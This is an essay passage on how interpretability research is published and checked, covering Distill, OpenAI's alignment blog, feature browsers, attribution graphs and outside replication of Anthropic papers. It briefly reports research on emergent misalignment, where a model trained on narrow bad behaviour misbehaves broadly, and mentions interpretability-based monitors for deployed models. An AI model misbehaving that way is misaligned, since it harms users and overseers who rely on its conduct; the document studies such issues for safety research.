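Anthropic's site replaced the Circuits thread as a place to publish small and early results, and other laboratories later set up their own outlets. OpenAI opened an alignment research blog in December 2025. *Hello World*, the first post, describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". OpenAI labels the contents "Informal updates from the OpenAI team" on the blog's front page.

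An OpenAI researcher explained the reason for the blog in a LessWrong post, *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*. The company was doing more safety research than the researcher had expected on joining, but much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog, and most of the staff weren't on LessWrong. Distill's editors had a similar worry about high standards in 2018.

Interpretability work appeared there from the start. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) continued earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on some narrow bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. The earlier method compared a model's features before and after such training.

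Another post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, is about features that became less active after the training. When the researchers artificially raised these features one at a time, several made the misaligned model behave well again. When they lowered the same features in the original model, many had only a limited ability to make it misbehave. A lopsided result like this is useful to specialists but might be hard to get accepted as a paper.

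OpenAI chooses what appears on the blog and relies on readers' feedback to test it. An early correction came from a LessWrong commenter, who objected that *Hello World* presented self-improving AI as something OpenAI would build, without asking whether anyone could build it safely. An OpenAI researcher agreed that the post should have covered this, and the company added a footnote with its position. The objection concerned wording, so it doesn't show how well readers' feedback catches experimental mistakes.

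Google DeepMind's interpretability team has mostly not used a separate site for informal work. In April 2024 it began posting collections of short notes on the Alignment Forum, modelled on Anthropic's. These include replications and negative results that fell below the team's bar for a paper. The team had posted its fifth collection by mid-2026.

A commenter under OpenAI's announcement suggested that Google DeepMind copy the blog. Someone from Google DeepMind replied that a separate website does little for readers and mainly attaches the company's brand to the research. They added that extra reach helps weak work as much as strong work, which they considered a drawback for informal results. The first commenter then withdrew the suggestion.

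This is a fair criticism of company blogs and an argument for the kind of neutral venue that Distill used to provide. One advantage of company pages over Distill is that their ownership is obvious. Anderson had pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs put their names on their house journals, and he wanted Google to do the same if Distill was a Google house journal.

### What nobody has replaced

Oderinwale, writing for the Topos Institute, a research non-profit, concluded in April 2025 that Distill had no successor. The essay offers an argument but no new data, and it treats Distill as a journal that explained existing ideas, although Distill also published original research. Anthropic's site is clearly a successor for research on circuits. The conclusion is more persuasive for polished explanations of other people's work, which VISxAI and ICLR select and review, but without the weeks of hands-on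 editing that Distill's early authors received.

Oderinwale largely agrees with the editors about why Distill stopped. Each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a specialist in the subject, and the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. Academics are also too busy for work that doesn't advance their careers, so a new Distill would mainly attract people outside universities. Oderinwale suggests building diagrams that authors can reuse in their own articles, and funding or formally crediting explanatory work.

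Another gap is a permanent record for each article, which Distill provided through DOIs. An individual who wants a DOI for a web page has to pay fees, arrange stable hosting and keep the article's registered details up to date. Oderinwale proposes that a shared publisher do this for small projects.

Distill also gave readers a recognised place to object, though Oderinwale found its GitHub threads clumsy and would let people comment directly on the text. Better tools may not be enough, since alphaXiv already lets anyone comment on arXiv papers and most of them have no comments. Oderinwale thinks researchers may fear that criticising their peers will damage their own reputations. If so, this is a problem for the Distill editors' plan, which depends on people volunteering to review important papers after their authors have published them.

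## What can a reader check in an interactive article?

An interactive article can let people check parts of the work for themselves, even if they would never criticise it in public. A printed chart shows the result of one set of choices, and a reader who wants to see the results of other choices needs the author's code and data. In Distill's launch announcement, Nielsen wrote that an ideal article would let people work directly with machine learning models on the page, and that "readers" was no longer a sufficient word for them. How close an article can come to this depends a lot on its subject.

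### Diagrams that recalculate

In 2018, Distill's editors picked out Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* as one of the best examples of the format. It concerns the way training adjusts a network's weights. In gradient descent, the basic method, a program repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Momentum gives this method a short memory, so each step also carries on part of the previous one. If *w* stands for the weights and *z* for the remembered step, the rule is

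*z*(new) = *βz* + slope of the error at *w*

*w*(new) = *w* − *αz*(new)

where *α* sets the size of the steps and *β* sets how much the method remembers. With *β* = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent.

The reader can drag sliders for *α* and *β* and watch the effect. Another diagram splits the error into three parts that shrink at different speeds. Its error surface curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another. By Goh's formulas, the slowest part of the error then shrinks by at best about 2% a step without momentum and, in the long run, about 18% a step with it. A reader can try the settings and check whether the diagram matches these rates, or look for settings where the method goes wrong. But the text and the diagram use the same equations, so a mistake in the equations would appear in both.

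The best-documented benefit was to the author. According to Distill, Goh found gaps in his thinking when he turned his mental picture into a working diagram, because momentum changed the balance between the fast and slow parts of the problem in surprising ways. This account comes from editors who were proud of the article, but it is plausible because a program has to produce something for every position of a slider, including ones the author never considered.

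Goh's equations run easily in a browser, and so do some small networks. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal's case for the format, includes a handwriting model that shows its internal activity as it responds. Readers can give it their own examples, so they aren't limited to inputs the authors selected. Large language models are too big to run in a browser, so articles about them mostly show results that the authors computed in advance.

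### Notebooks

Some Distill articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, which are web pages of code that readers can run and edit without installing anything. Readers could reproduce a figure, change the code and sometimes run a new experiment within minutes. The editors called this "active reproducibility", meaning that authors made their work convenient to repeat, not just possible to repeat.

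By August 2018, over 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles linking to them. Some presumably only looked at the code. Still, 6,000 is far more than the two or three reviewers who see a typical paper before publication, and one attentive reader is enough to find a bug. Distill didn't report how many readers changed anything or whether they found mistakes.

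Running a notebook unchanged shows only that the code produces the figure. If the code contains an error, the reader will reproduce it. A reader learns more by changing the inputs, but the notebook may still start from data the authors prepared. Nakkiran's check of the adversarial examples paper had this limit where he relied on a dataset the paper's authors had supplied.

### Browsing features

In research on language models, readers are more likely to find a feature browser. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes thousands of feature displays. Each shows the text snippets that activate a feature most strongly, with the relevant words highlighted, followed by snippets that activate it progressively less. It also lists the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to write next.

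These displays let a reader judge whether the authors' label fits a feature. Examples that activate the feature weakly are useful because weak activity often mixes several meanings. Ameisen and colleagues also displayed 50 randomly chosen features from each of two models, so readers can see ordinary features as well as those picked to illustrate the findings.

The examples can still mislead, because they depend on which texts were searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the ten sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

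Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets and 14% of the random sets, so they weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. But the pattern depended on the source of the text, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in BERT's internal activity, which correspond to no particular neuron, and found patterns about as often as they did for neurons.

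Ameisen and colleagues drew their examples from four public datasets, including chat logs, which reduces this risk. They could also check some of their own labels, which is rarely possible. For features involved in adding two numbers below 100, they could run all 10,000 possible sums and see when each feature was active. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected labels to be even less accurate for vaguer subjects, such as the subtle differences between a model's refusals to answer. A reader who has only the text examples could easily make the same mistakes.

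### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a clickable map of the steps a model takes on one prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for some of the model's internal parts. The replacement is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and its features affect each other in ways that are easier to trace. For a given prompt, each active feature then becomes a point on the map. An arrow from one feature to another represents its direct effect, with strength

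*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

One prompt is the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by the first letter of its acronym, which the model correctly completes with "DAG". On the map, paths lead from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG". The reader can hover over a point to see its text examples, click on it for more information, select a smaller set of points, and group points that seem to have the same role.

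A reader can check how features are grouped in a simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues grouped theirs by hand, didn't try to measure how good the groups were, and left readers to judge whether they made sense. A reader can open the detailed map behind the diagram and decide that two features in one box don't belong together.

The detailed map is incomplete too. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the less influential parts. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues linked to versions with 236, 137, 55 and 27 points, so a reader can compare them to see what the simplification removed. Their completeness score, which measures roughly how much of the important input the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 for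 the largest version to 0.70 for the default 55-point version and 0.58 for the smallest.

Other omissions affect every version. The graphs don't show why the model attends to one earlier word and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, supplies "Sally" when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting step, in which induction heads find the word that followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and they concentrated on examples where it mattered less. In another case, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled letters. Almost every point in the graph for the scrambled words stood for unexplained error, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

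The replacement might also reach the model's answer by a different route, so Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis. They test it by changing features inside the real model and checking whether the effects match the arrows. On 36 + 59, reversing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. They warned readers against overinterpreting such numbers. In general, the graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers further into the model and much less well many layers later.

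The reader can see the results of these tests but can't run new ones on the page. Anthropic chose the prompts and doesn't release the model's weights, though outsiders have built tools that make similar graphs for open models.

### The argument for looking at more than a score

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn explain why they and other Anthropic researchers built displays like these instead of reporting a few scores. They begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They argue that any single number hides most of a complicated result, so researchers need to know exactly what the number measures before they rely on it.

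In a mature field, researchers are often choosing between a few well-understood hypotheses and can pick a measurement that separates them. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability hasn't reached that stage. A physicist in the 1800s who carefully compared every available explanation of the Sun's energy would still have missed the right one, because nuclear physics was unknown. Olah and Jermyn complain that some interpretability papers define a score and measure it carefully but never establish that it tracks the property of interest. Their own team made this mistake with a training method that looked promising until someone examined the features.

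Line plots and tables are popular partly because they work in every field, but they usually need one number per result. Olah and Jermyn compare the custom displays used in interpretability research to the glassware that early chemists made for themselves.

To tell a real discovery from an illusion, they propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise, a fault of the instrument or the result of something else. Their examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope, the elaborate shapes that appear when the program DeepDream alters an image to excite a network, and the connections between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, from the Circuits thread. They think such patterns count as evidence even if someone picked them out of hundreds of dull observations, because they are so unlikely to arise by chance.

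Hooke's drawings are an easy case because lenses don't contain cells. Other sources of structure are harder to rule out with a neural network, since the input has structure of its own. Olah and Jermyn make this point themselves about saliency maps for image classifiers, which can look impressively detailed because the original photograph was detailed.

Adebayo and colleagues had demonstrated the problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They found that some of these maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier. They concluded that looking at a map isn't enough to tell whether it depends on the classifier at all. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld disputed part of the wider study, arguing that some of its conclusions may have come from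 the tasks it used and not from faults in the maps. But they agreed that nobody had a good way to evaluate the maps beyond looking at them.

### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders may have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on ordinary language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then tried to identify from the explanation which words activated the feature. In many settings, the explanations for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. One possible reason is that language itself has a structure of rare, distinct concepts, and a random network preserves much of that structure.

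Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few specific words at every depth, while later features in the trained models were less tied to particular words. This partly supports Olah and Jermyn, because the score did not capture a difference that someone reading the examples might notice. Heap and colleagues printed random samples of features from each version, so readers can look for themselves. But they established the difference with another metric, which measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words, and they needed the random models for comparison.

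In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also found that standard scores can make autoencoders look better than they are. On artificial data where they knew the true features, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. On a standard interpretability score, random baselines reached 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders reached 0.90.

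These results support the warning about scores, but they also weaken the case for judging features by looking at examples. A feature browser for a random network might contain many convincing examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers routinely run the same analysis on a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful brain activity because the standard analysis left out a statistical correction. An interactive article could show the random network's features beside the trained network's so that readers could compare them.

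This comparison wouldn't settle what a real pattern means. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could agree there is a pattern in the curve detectors' connections and still disagree about how to interpret it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a harder case, in which several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. Networks often have backup routes to the same answer, so an experiment can confirm that one route works without showing that the model normally relies on it.

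A reader who clicks through a graph until an explanation emerges has found an explanation worth testing. To test it, they would need to predict what happens on new prompts, or after a change to the model, before looking at the result. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is very easy to fool oneself with this kind of research. A good display can help a reader find an explanation, but it can also make an untested one feel more certain than it is.

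### Whether interaction helps readers

Few studies test whole interactive articles, but education researchers have found that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone, and that dividing material into segments helps. Large publishers rarely share usage figures. The New York Times has reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything beyond the static content, which fits Distill's 3%.

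None of this measures how well readers find mistakes. Researchers could test that directly by giving two groups the same article with a planted error, one as a static page and one with working diagrams, and counting how many people in each group noticed it. The result would probably depend on the type of diagram, since Goh's sliders take seconds to try, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand even after simplification.

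### Cost and preservation

Distill didn't require interactive diagrams. Its estimate of over 100 hours per article fits Olah's experience. He wrote on his blog, colah, in 2017 that most of his own explanatory articles had taken 50 to 200 hours. He gave the same range for Distill-style articles in 2025, posting as colah3 on the discussion site Hacker News.

Olah thought AI assistants could help quite a bit with programming the diagrams, which had taken a significant part of the time. Coding assistants have improved greatly since then, so the programming probably takes less time now. But he added that much of the editors' time had gone into other work. As far as he remembered, they wrote none of the code for Goh's article but still spent tens of hours commenting on its text and diagrams.

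*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* shows the skills an interactive article can require. Its author drew diagrams in the design program Illustrator and coded demonstrations in JavaScript. A laboratory can reduce the work per article by reusing one interface, as Anthropic does with its feature displays. Ameisen and colleagues also released the code for their graph interface. Goh's sliders, by contrast, were specific to one piece of mathematics.

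Interactive diagrams may also break within a few years because web technology changes quickly. When Distill published an article, it moved the source files to its own GitHub account to preserve them, but someone may still have to repair the code before it runs in a future browser. The Parametric Press, a digital magazine of interactive articles, goes further by offering a downloadable archive of each article that can replay the page without its original servers. If only the text and still pictures survive, later readers will be able to read the interpretation of a graph but not open the features behind it.

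## Who checks a Transformer Circuits paper?

Nobody outside Anthropic has to approve a paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Ameisen and colleagues published their attribution graphs. Anthropic opened the site in December 2021 with "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", a long paper about very small language models. YouTube videos explained the findings in more detail than the paper, and the team also published exercises and pages about two of its software tools.

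Since then, most additions to the thread have been full papers and the periodic Circuits Updates. It also has a few informal notes, which are longer than most update entries but less finished than papers. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss a problem that arises when researchers try to explain a whole model, not just its answer to one prompt. They call it "an informal note" in the first line and describe the findings as preliminary.

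The full papers look like journal articles, and their citation details give "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. Some are also on arXiv, including the 2022 papers on induction heads and toy models of superposition, and a 2026 paper on how a language model represents emotions. The 2021 paper and *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that made sparse autoencoders popular, appeared only on Anthropic's site. None of the four papers from 2021 to 2023 has a conference version. The closest peer-reviewed equivalent is an ICLR paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were working on sparse autoencoders at the same time as Anthropic.

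### Readers before release

Outsiders don't decide what appears, but many read the drafts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) thank fifteen people outside the company for detailed comments. Four of them, including Cunningham, co-wrote the competing paper. Another was Bruno Olshausen, who did some of the early work on sparse coding, the older technique that sparse autoencoders approximate. A conference paper usually gets three or four reviewers, who are rarely as well chosen as these readers.

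Readers of an ICLR paper can see what reviewers objected to and whether the authors did anything about it, but an acknowledgement shows only that someone commented.

The contributions statement gives more detail about checks inside the team. Adam Jermyn scored a random set of features by hand, using a rubric that gave up to 14 points for how well a feature's activity and effects fitted a single interpretation. Adly Templeton made models with shuffled weights for comparison. Brian Chen produced the counterexamples that turned the team against an approach it had hoped would work.

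The hope was that if a language model's neurons fired rarely enough, each would come to stand for one thing. Chen trained models whose neurons typically fired alone, and the neurons still mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose that four situations, A to D, are equally likely and each calls for a different next word, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in that case and has to guess among three words in the others. Its average error, on the measure used to train language models, is

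¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two words, and the error is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training pushes toward the lower number, and so toward the neuron that mixes A and B. A reviewer would have been pleased to find this argument, but someone on the team found it before the company had committed to the opposite view in print.

Short notes get a lighter version of the same review. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Harish Kamath edited a note that Nicholas Turner co-wrote, and in the June edition Turner edited one that Kamath co-wrote. Colleagues who swap roles like this can catch unclear writing and obvious mistakes, but they probably share most of their assumptions.

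### Comments on the toy models paper

The team also publishes comments from outsiders with some papers, an idea it took from Distill's Circuits thread and discussion article. The authors invite comments from researchers they have already discussed early results with. Anthropic's 2022 paper "Toy Models of Superposition" has an especially full set of comments.

For that paper, the authors trained networks so small that they could decide for themselves what the features were. A network receives a list *x* of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list of numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

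*x*′ = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Here *W* holds the weights, *b* holds an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network keeps only the most important features when features are often active, but when they are rarely active it also packs in extra ones by superposition, which causes some confusion between them. The change between these behaviours is abrupt.

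Outside researchers reported five partial replications of this work. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reproduced every plot in the two sections that establish the effect and the abrupt change. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiments in the same two sections. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots of the basic results, of the geometry and of sudden jumps during training, and found doing so surprisingly easy. Spencer Becker-Kahn reproduced some of the key graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, repeated the basic results and the whole section on networks in which individual neurons matter, and got identical results.

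The people who replicated the results all wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code can't explain the agreement. This is a much stronger check than running the published notebook, which covers only some of the diagrams.

Two of the groups also found something new. Sachan's plots of the abrupt change looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU, and Redwood developed this finding into a separate paper.

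McGrath worked out the exact error for the smallest case, in which two features are compressed into a single number. One solution in the paper gives the features opposite weights, +1 and −1. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the network correctly returns 0.8 and 0. If they are active at 0.8 and 0.6, they nearly cancel, and it returns 0.2 and 0. McGrath found a second solution, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network returns the average of the two features. It turns 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.7 and 0.7, but a lone 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.4. This second solution does better when both features are important and usually active together by chance. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could happen without a correlation between the features.

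The authors had defined a measure of how much of a dimension each feature takes up. They noticed, but did not derive, that these measures added up to the number of dimensions when the features were packed efficiently. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the pattern by pointing out that for evenly spread features the measure is nearly the same as the "leverage score", a quantity from linear algebra whose total is known to equal the number of dimensions.

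Other comments reported follow-up work. Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, who had also worked on the original paper, trained toy networks without mixed-meaning neurons and suggested that this might not hurt performance, at least in some cases. By the following year, Bricken and colleagues had reported that this result seemed to be specific to the task Jermyn's team had chosen. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge invented a set of features, mixed them together, and recovered them almost exactly with a sparse autoencoder. Their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive, but Anthropic later credited them with concentrating on the method while its own team was still treating it as one option among several.

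Neel Nanda, who had co-written the thread's first paper at Anthropic and was by then working independently, ran the most demanding test of the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Other researchers had trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity with a small neural network, but not with the simple linear method that should work for directions. This looked like evidence against the assumption. Chris Olah predicted that the model was using directions for a different set of features, and Nanda found them. The model, which made moves for both players, recorded whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The linear method worked with those categories.

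Olah made the prediction when the evidence pointed against it, so the assumption could easily have failed. The replications of the toy networks were less likely to fail, because the networks are simple and were clearly described. They show that the toy results are real, but not that large language models behave the same way. The authors were much less sure that the geometry and training dynamics would carry over. None of the invited commentators argued that the toy networks were a poor model of large language models.

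People kept checking the paper after the comments closed. *Toy Models of Superposition – Code Companion* (2024) is by a reader who found the paper in the autumn of 2023, started recreating its plots, and decided the next spring to replicate all of them.

### Nanda's replication and the rare features

Nanda also did the best-documented check of a later paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023. The paper broke the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into thousands of features. Bricken and colleagues had trained the model on public text rather than Anthropic's own data to make the work easier to reproduce. Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model, whose weights were public, and summarised the results in a comment published with the paper.

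Nanda found the same main result, that a significant fraction of the features made sense to a human reader. He also checked how many neurons each feature drew on. About 4% of features were mostly a single neuron, another 4% combined two to ten, and the remaining 92% were spread across many neurons, which supports the paper's claim that the method finds more than the neurons themselves. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough training code, so people without access to Anthropic's work could start from his.

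He also found that more than half of his features were active on fewer than one in 10,000 words or word fragments. For each feature, an autoencoder has encoder weights, which determine when the feature is active, and decoder weights, which hold the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The rare features had different decoder directions, but their encoder directions were almost all the same. On one input, 95% of these supposedly separate features were active at once.

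Bricken and colleagues had already seen a cluster of rare features in their own autoencoders, and wrote in an appendix that it appeared to be an artefact of training and not a property of the language model. In his comment, Nanda reported that his rare features shared a direction, which stayed the same when he started training from different random numbers. He concluded that the direction was probably "a true thing about the model", but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced an autoencoder to avoid it, the rare features lined up along a new direction.

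The team offered an explanation four months later. In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote that the rare features put nearly all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are only weakly active on any text. The encoder computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

where *x* is the activity of the neurons and *c* is a fixed list of numbers that it subtracts first. For a neuron that hardly ever does anything, *x* stays close to zero, so the encoder sees nearly the same number, −*c*, every time. A weight with the opposite sign to that number pushes the feature down on every input.

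The penalty that keeps most features inactive pushes a new feature down whenever it fires. The feature survives if it finds a useful direction early enough. Otherwise, training shifts its weights from ordinary neurons to nearly silent ones. These are the same neurons for every failed feature, so the failed features end up pointing the same way.

Nanda was right that the direction was real and the same in every run, which the paper had missed. But the features were still a by-product of training, as the original appendix had said. Both findings hold because the nearly silent neurons belong to the language model, which doesn't change between runs, while the failed features come from the autoencoder. Nanda's inference that the direction revealed something meaningful about the model seems to have been wrong, or at least much less interesting than it looked.

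Templeton and colleagues called this a possible explanation and said they had confirmed some of its implications on larger models. The explanation was useful because failed features took up most of the capacity of very wide autoencoders. The exchange didn't overturn anything in the paper's main text. It is a good example of a public replication prompting the authors to look again, but a reader of the 2023 paper finds Nanda's suggestion in the comments and the probable answer on another page.

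### Who gets asked, and what they can inspect

Anthropic's authors choose their own commentators. Distill's editors approached critics for their 2019 discussion article, but Anthropic doesn't have to look for sceptics or publish comments from people who think a paper is wrong.

The pool of outside readers is also small, and some of them later work with Anthropic. Jermyn commented in 2022 as an independent researcher and was an author at Anthropic a year later. Of the fifteen outsiders thanked in *Towards Monosemanticity*, at least four (Cunningham, Jonathan Marcus, Anna Golubeva and Nicholas Sofroniew) went on to write interpretability research with the company. There's no sign that this made them lenient, but it makes the line between a colleague's opinion and an outsider's less clear than it appears in the comment sections.

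Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells the models it studies and its case for being a responsible developer depends partly on being able to examine their internal workings. The team publishes some unwelcome findings, such as the warning by Ameisen and colleagues that their graphs were useless for many prompts. But outsiders can only see the negative results that the company chooses to release.

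Access is the hardest limit to get around. Anyone can train the toy networks of 2022, and the one-layer model of 2023 is small enough to imitate. But the 2025 papers are about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and without its weights an outsider can't check whether a feature works as described or whether the prompts in the papers are typical.

The usual reply is that researchers can check the method on other models. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library written mainly by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme. The library makes attribution graphs for models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its tutorial reproduces two examples that Anthropic had published for Haiku. In one, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas"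 to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those of another state changes the answer to that state's capital. In the other, the model has to give opposites in several languages, and the graphs show features that the languages share.

These examples, together with Goodfire's test on a known mechanism, are good evidence that circuit tracing can find real steps in a computation, but they don't confirm any particular graph of Haiku. If an example fails on a small open model, it's hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the smaller model does the task another way.

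### The workspace paper of July 2026

This problem came up again with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues published on the thread in July 2026. They argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. A shared "global workspace" has a similar role in some theories of the human brain.

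They find these representations with a technique called the Jacobian lens. At a given layer, they measure how a slight change in the model's activity would affect its final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for each word in the model's vocabulary is then

*scores* = *U* × *J* × *h*

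where *h* is the activity at that layer and *U* is the step that the model normally uses to turn its final activity into words. The top-scoring words are ones that the activity tends to make the model write at some point. In an example from the company's announcement, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the model has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the lens although it isn't in the question or the answer. When the researchers replace it with "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6.

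Anthropic published three outside comments on the paper in a separate document, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), and linked to it from the announcement. Unlike the 2022 comments, these have no published replies from the authors.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the version of the workspace theory that inspired much of the paper, corresponded with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the draft was still changing. They marked in italics the findings that came after their first version, so readers can see what the outside reading achieved. They had objected, for instance, that the lens found about 25 active concepts, when human working memory holds three or four items. A new analysis suggested that many of these words belonged together and that the model held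 perhaps six distinct ideas. They had also asked for evidence that a concept enters the workspace all at once, as it does in the brain. The team added an experiment with ambiguous input, in which the early layers represented both possibilities and the later ones quickly settled on one.

Few journal reviewers get authors to do this much new work in a few weeks. But Dehaene and Naccache had to rely on Anthropic to run the experiments, since the main subject was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They are also hardly neutral about a paper that finds their own theory's structure in a language model, and they called it a landmark.

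The second comment, from Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues who study AI consciousness, is more reserved. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that certain attention heads carry workspace information especially well on average. Butlin and colleagues replied that individual heads might still pass on only fragments, or pass them on imperfectly. They therefore found the evidence for one unified stream of information inconclusive. They also stressed that the paper doesn't show the separate specialist modules that a workspace connects in the traditional theory.

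Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, wrote the third. Anthropic had sent him an advance draft, and he rebuilt the lens with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. He considered the core claims replicated and called the paper's evidence for some kind of working memory "overwhelming". He declined to judge whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

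His detailed results are more mixed than this verdict. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, while tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Swapping a concept that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. If the model were using the intermediate concept to reach the answer, then in the middle layers swapping that concept should work better than swapping the answer, as Gurnee and colleagues had found in Claude.

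Nanda thought his questions might have been too easy, because a pair like France and Paris may be so closely related inside the model that changing one changes the other. He suggested that the failures on poetry and arithmetic might have come from his own mistakes or from using a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that the findings are particular to Claude or to the way the team tested it. The results on planned rhymes, sums and two-step questions were the hardest to reproduce, which matters because they are among the paper's most striking evidence for silent reasoning.

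Other people can at least try the method. Nanda used 25 prompts instead of Anthropic's 1,000, and the paper's own comparisons suggest that ten work nearly as well. His group also made a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors. Anthropic released code, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example.

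Uninvited critics had less time to respond than the invited commentators, who had read drafts before publication and whose assessments were available from the announcement. The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* attacks the paper's method as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues say that they take no position on subjective experience, which partly answers this objection. It is harder to dismiss the essay's practical complaint that the paper was too big to address in full while people were still discussing it.

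### The change of priorities in December 2026

The team has also published its research plans on the thread. Olah and four colleagues included a statement of priorities in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, and Lindsey's statement of 3 December 2026 has its own page on the site. Lindsey wrote that the team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words have been more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on them. Lindsey wrote that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

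This makes outside checking more important and harder. Nanda could rebuild the Jacobian lens on an open model in a few weeks. But a researcher measuring how often a monitor misses something in Claude would need Claude's internal activity and examples of user requests, and Anthropic would have to provide both.

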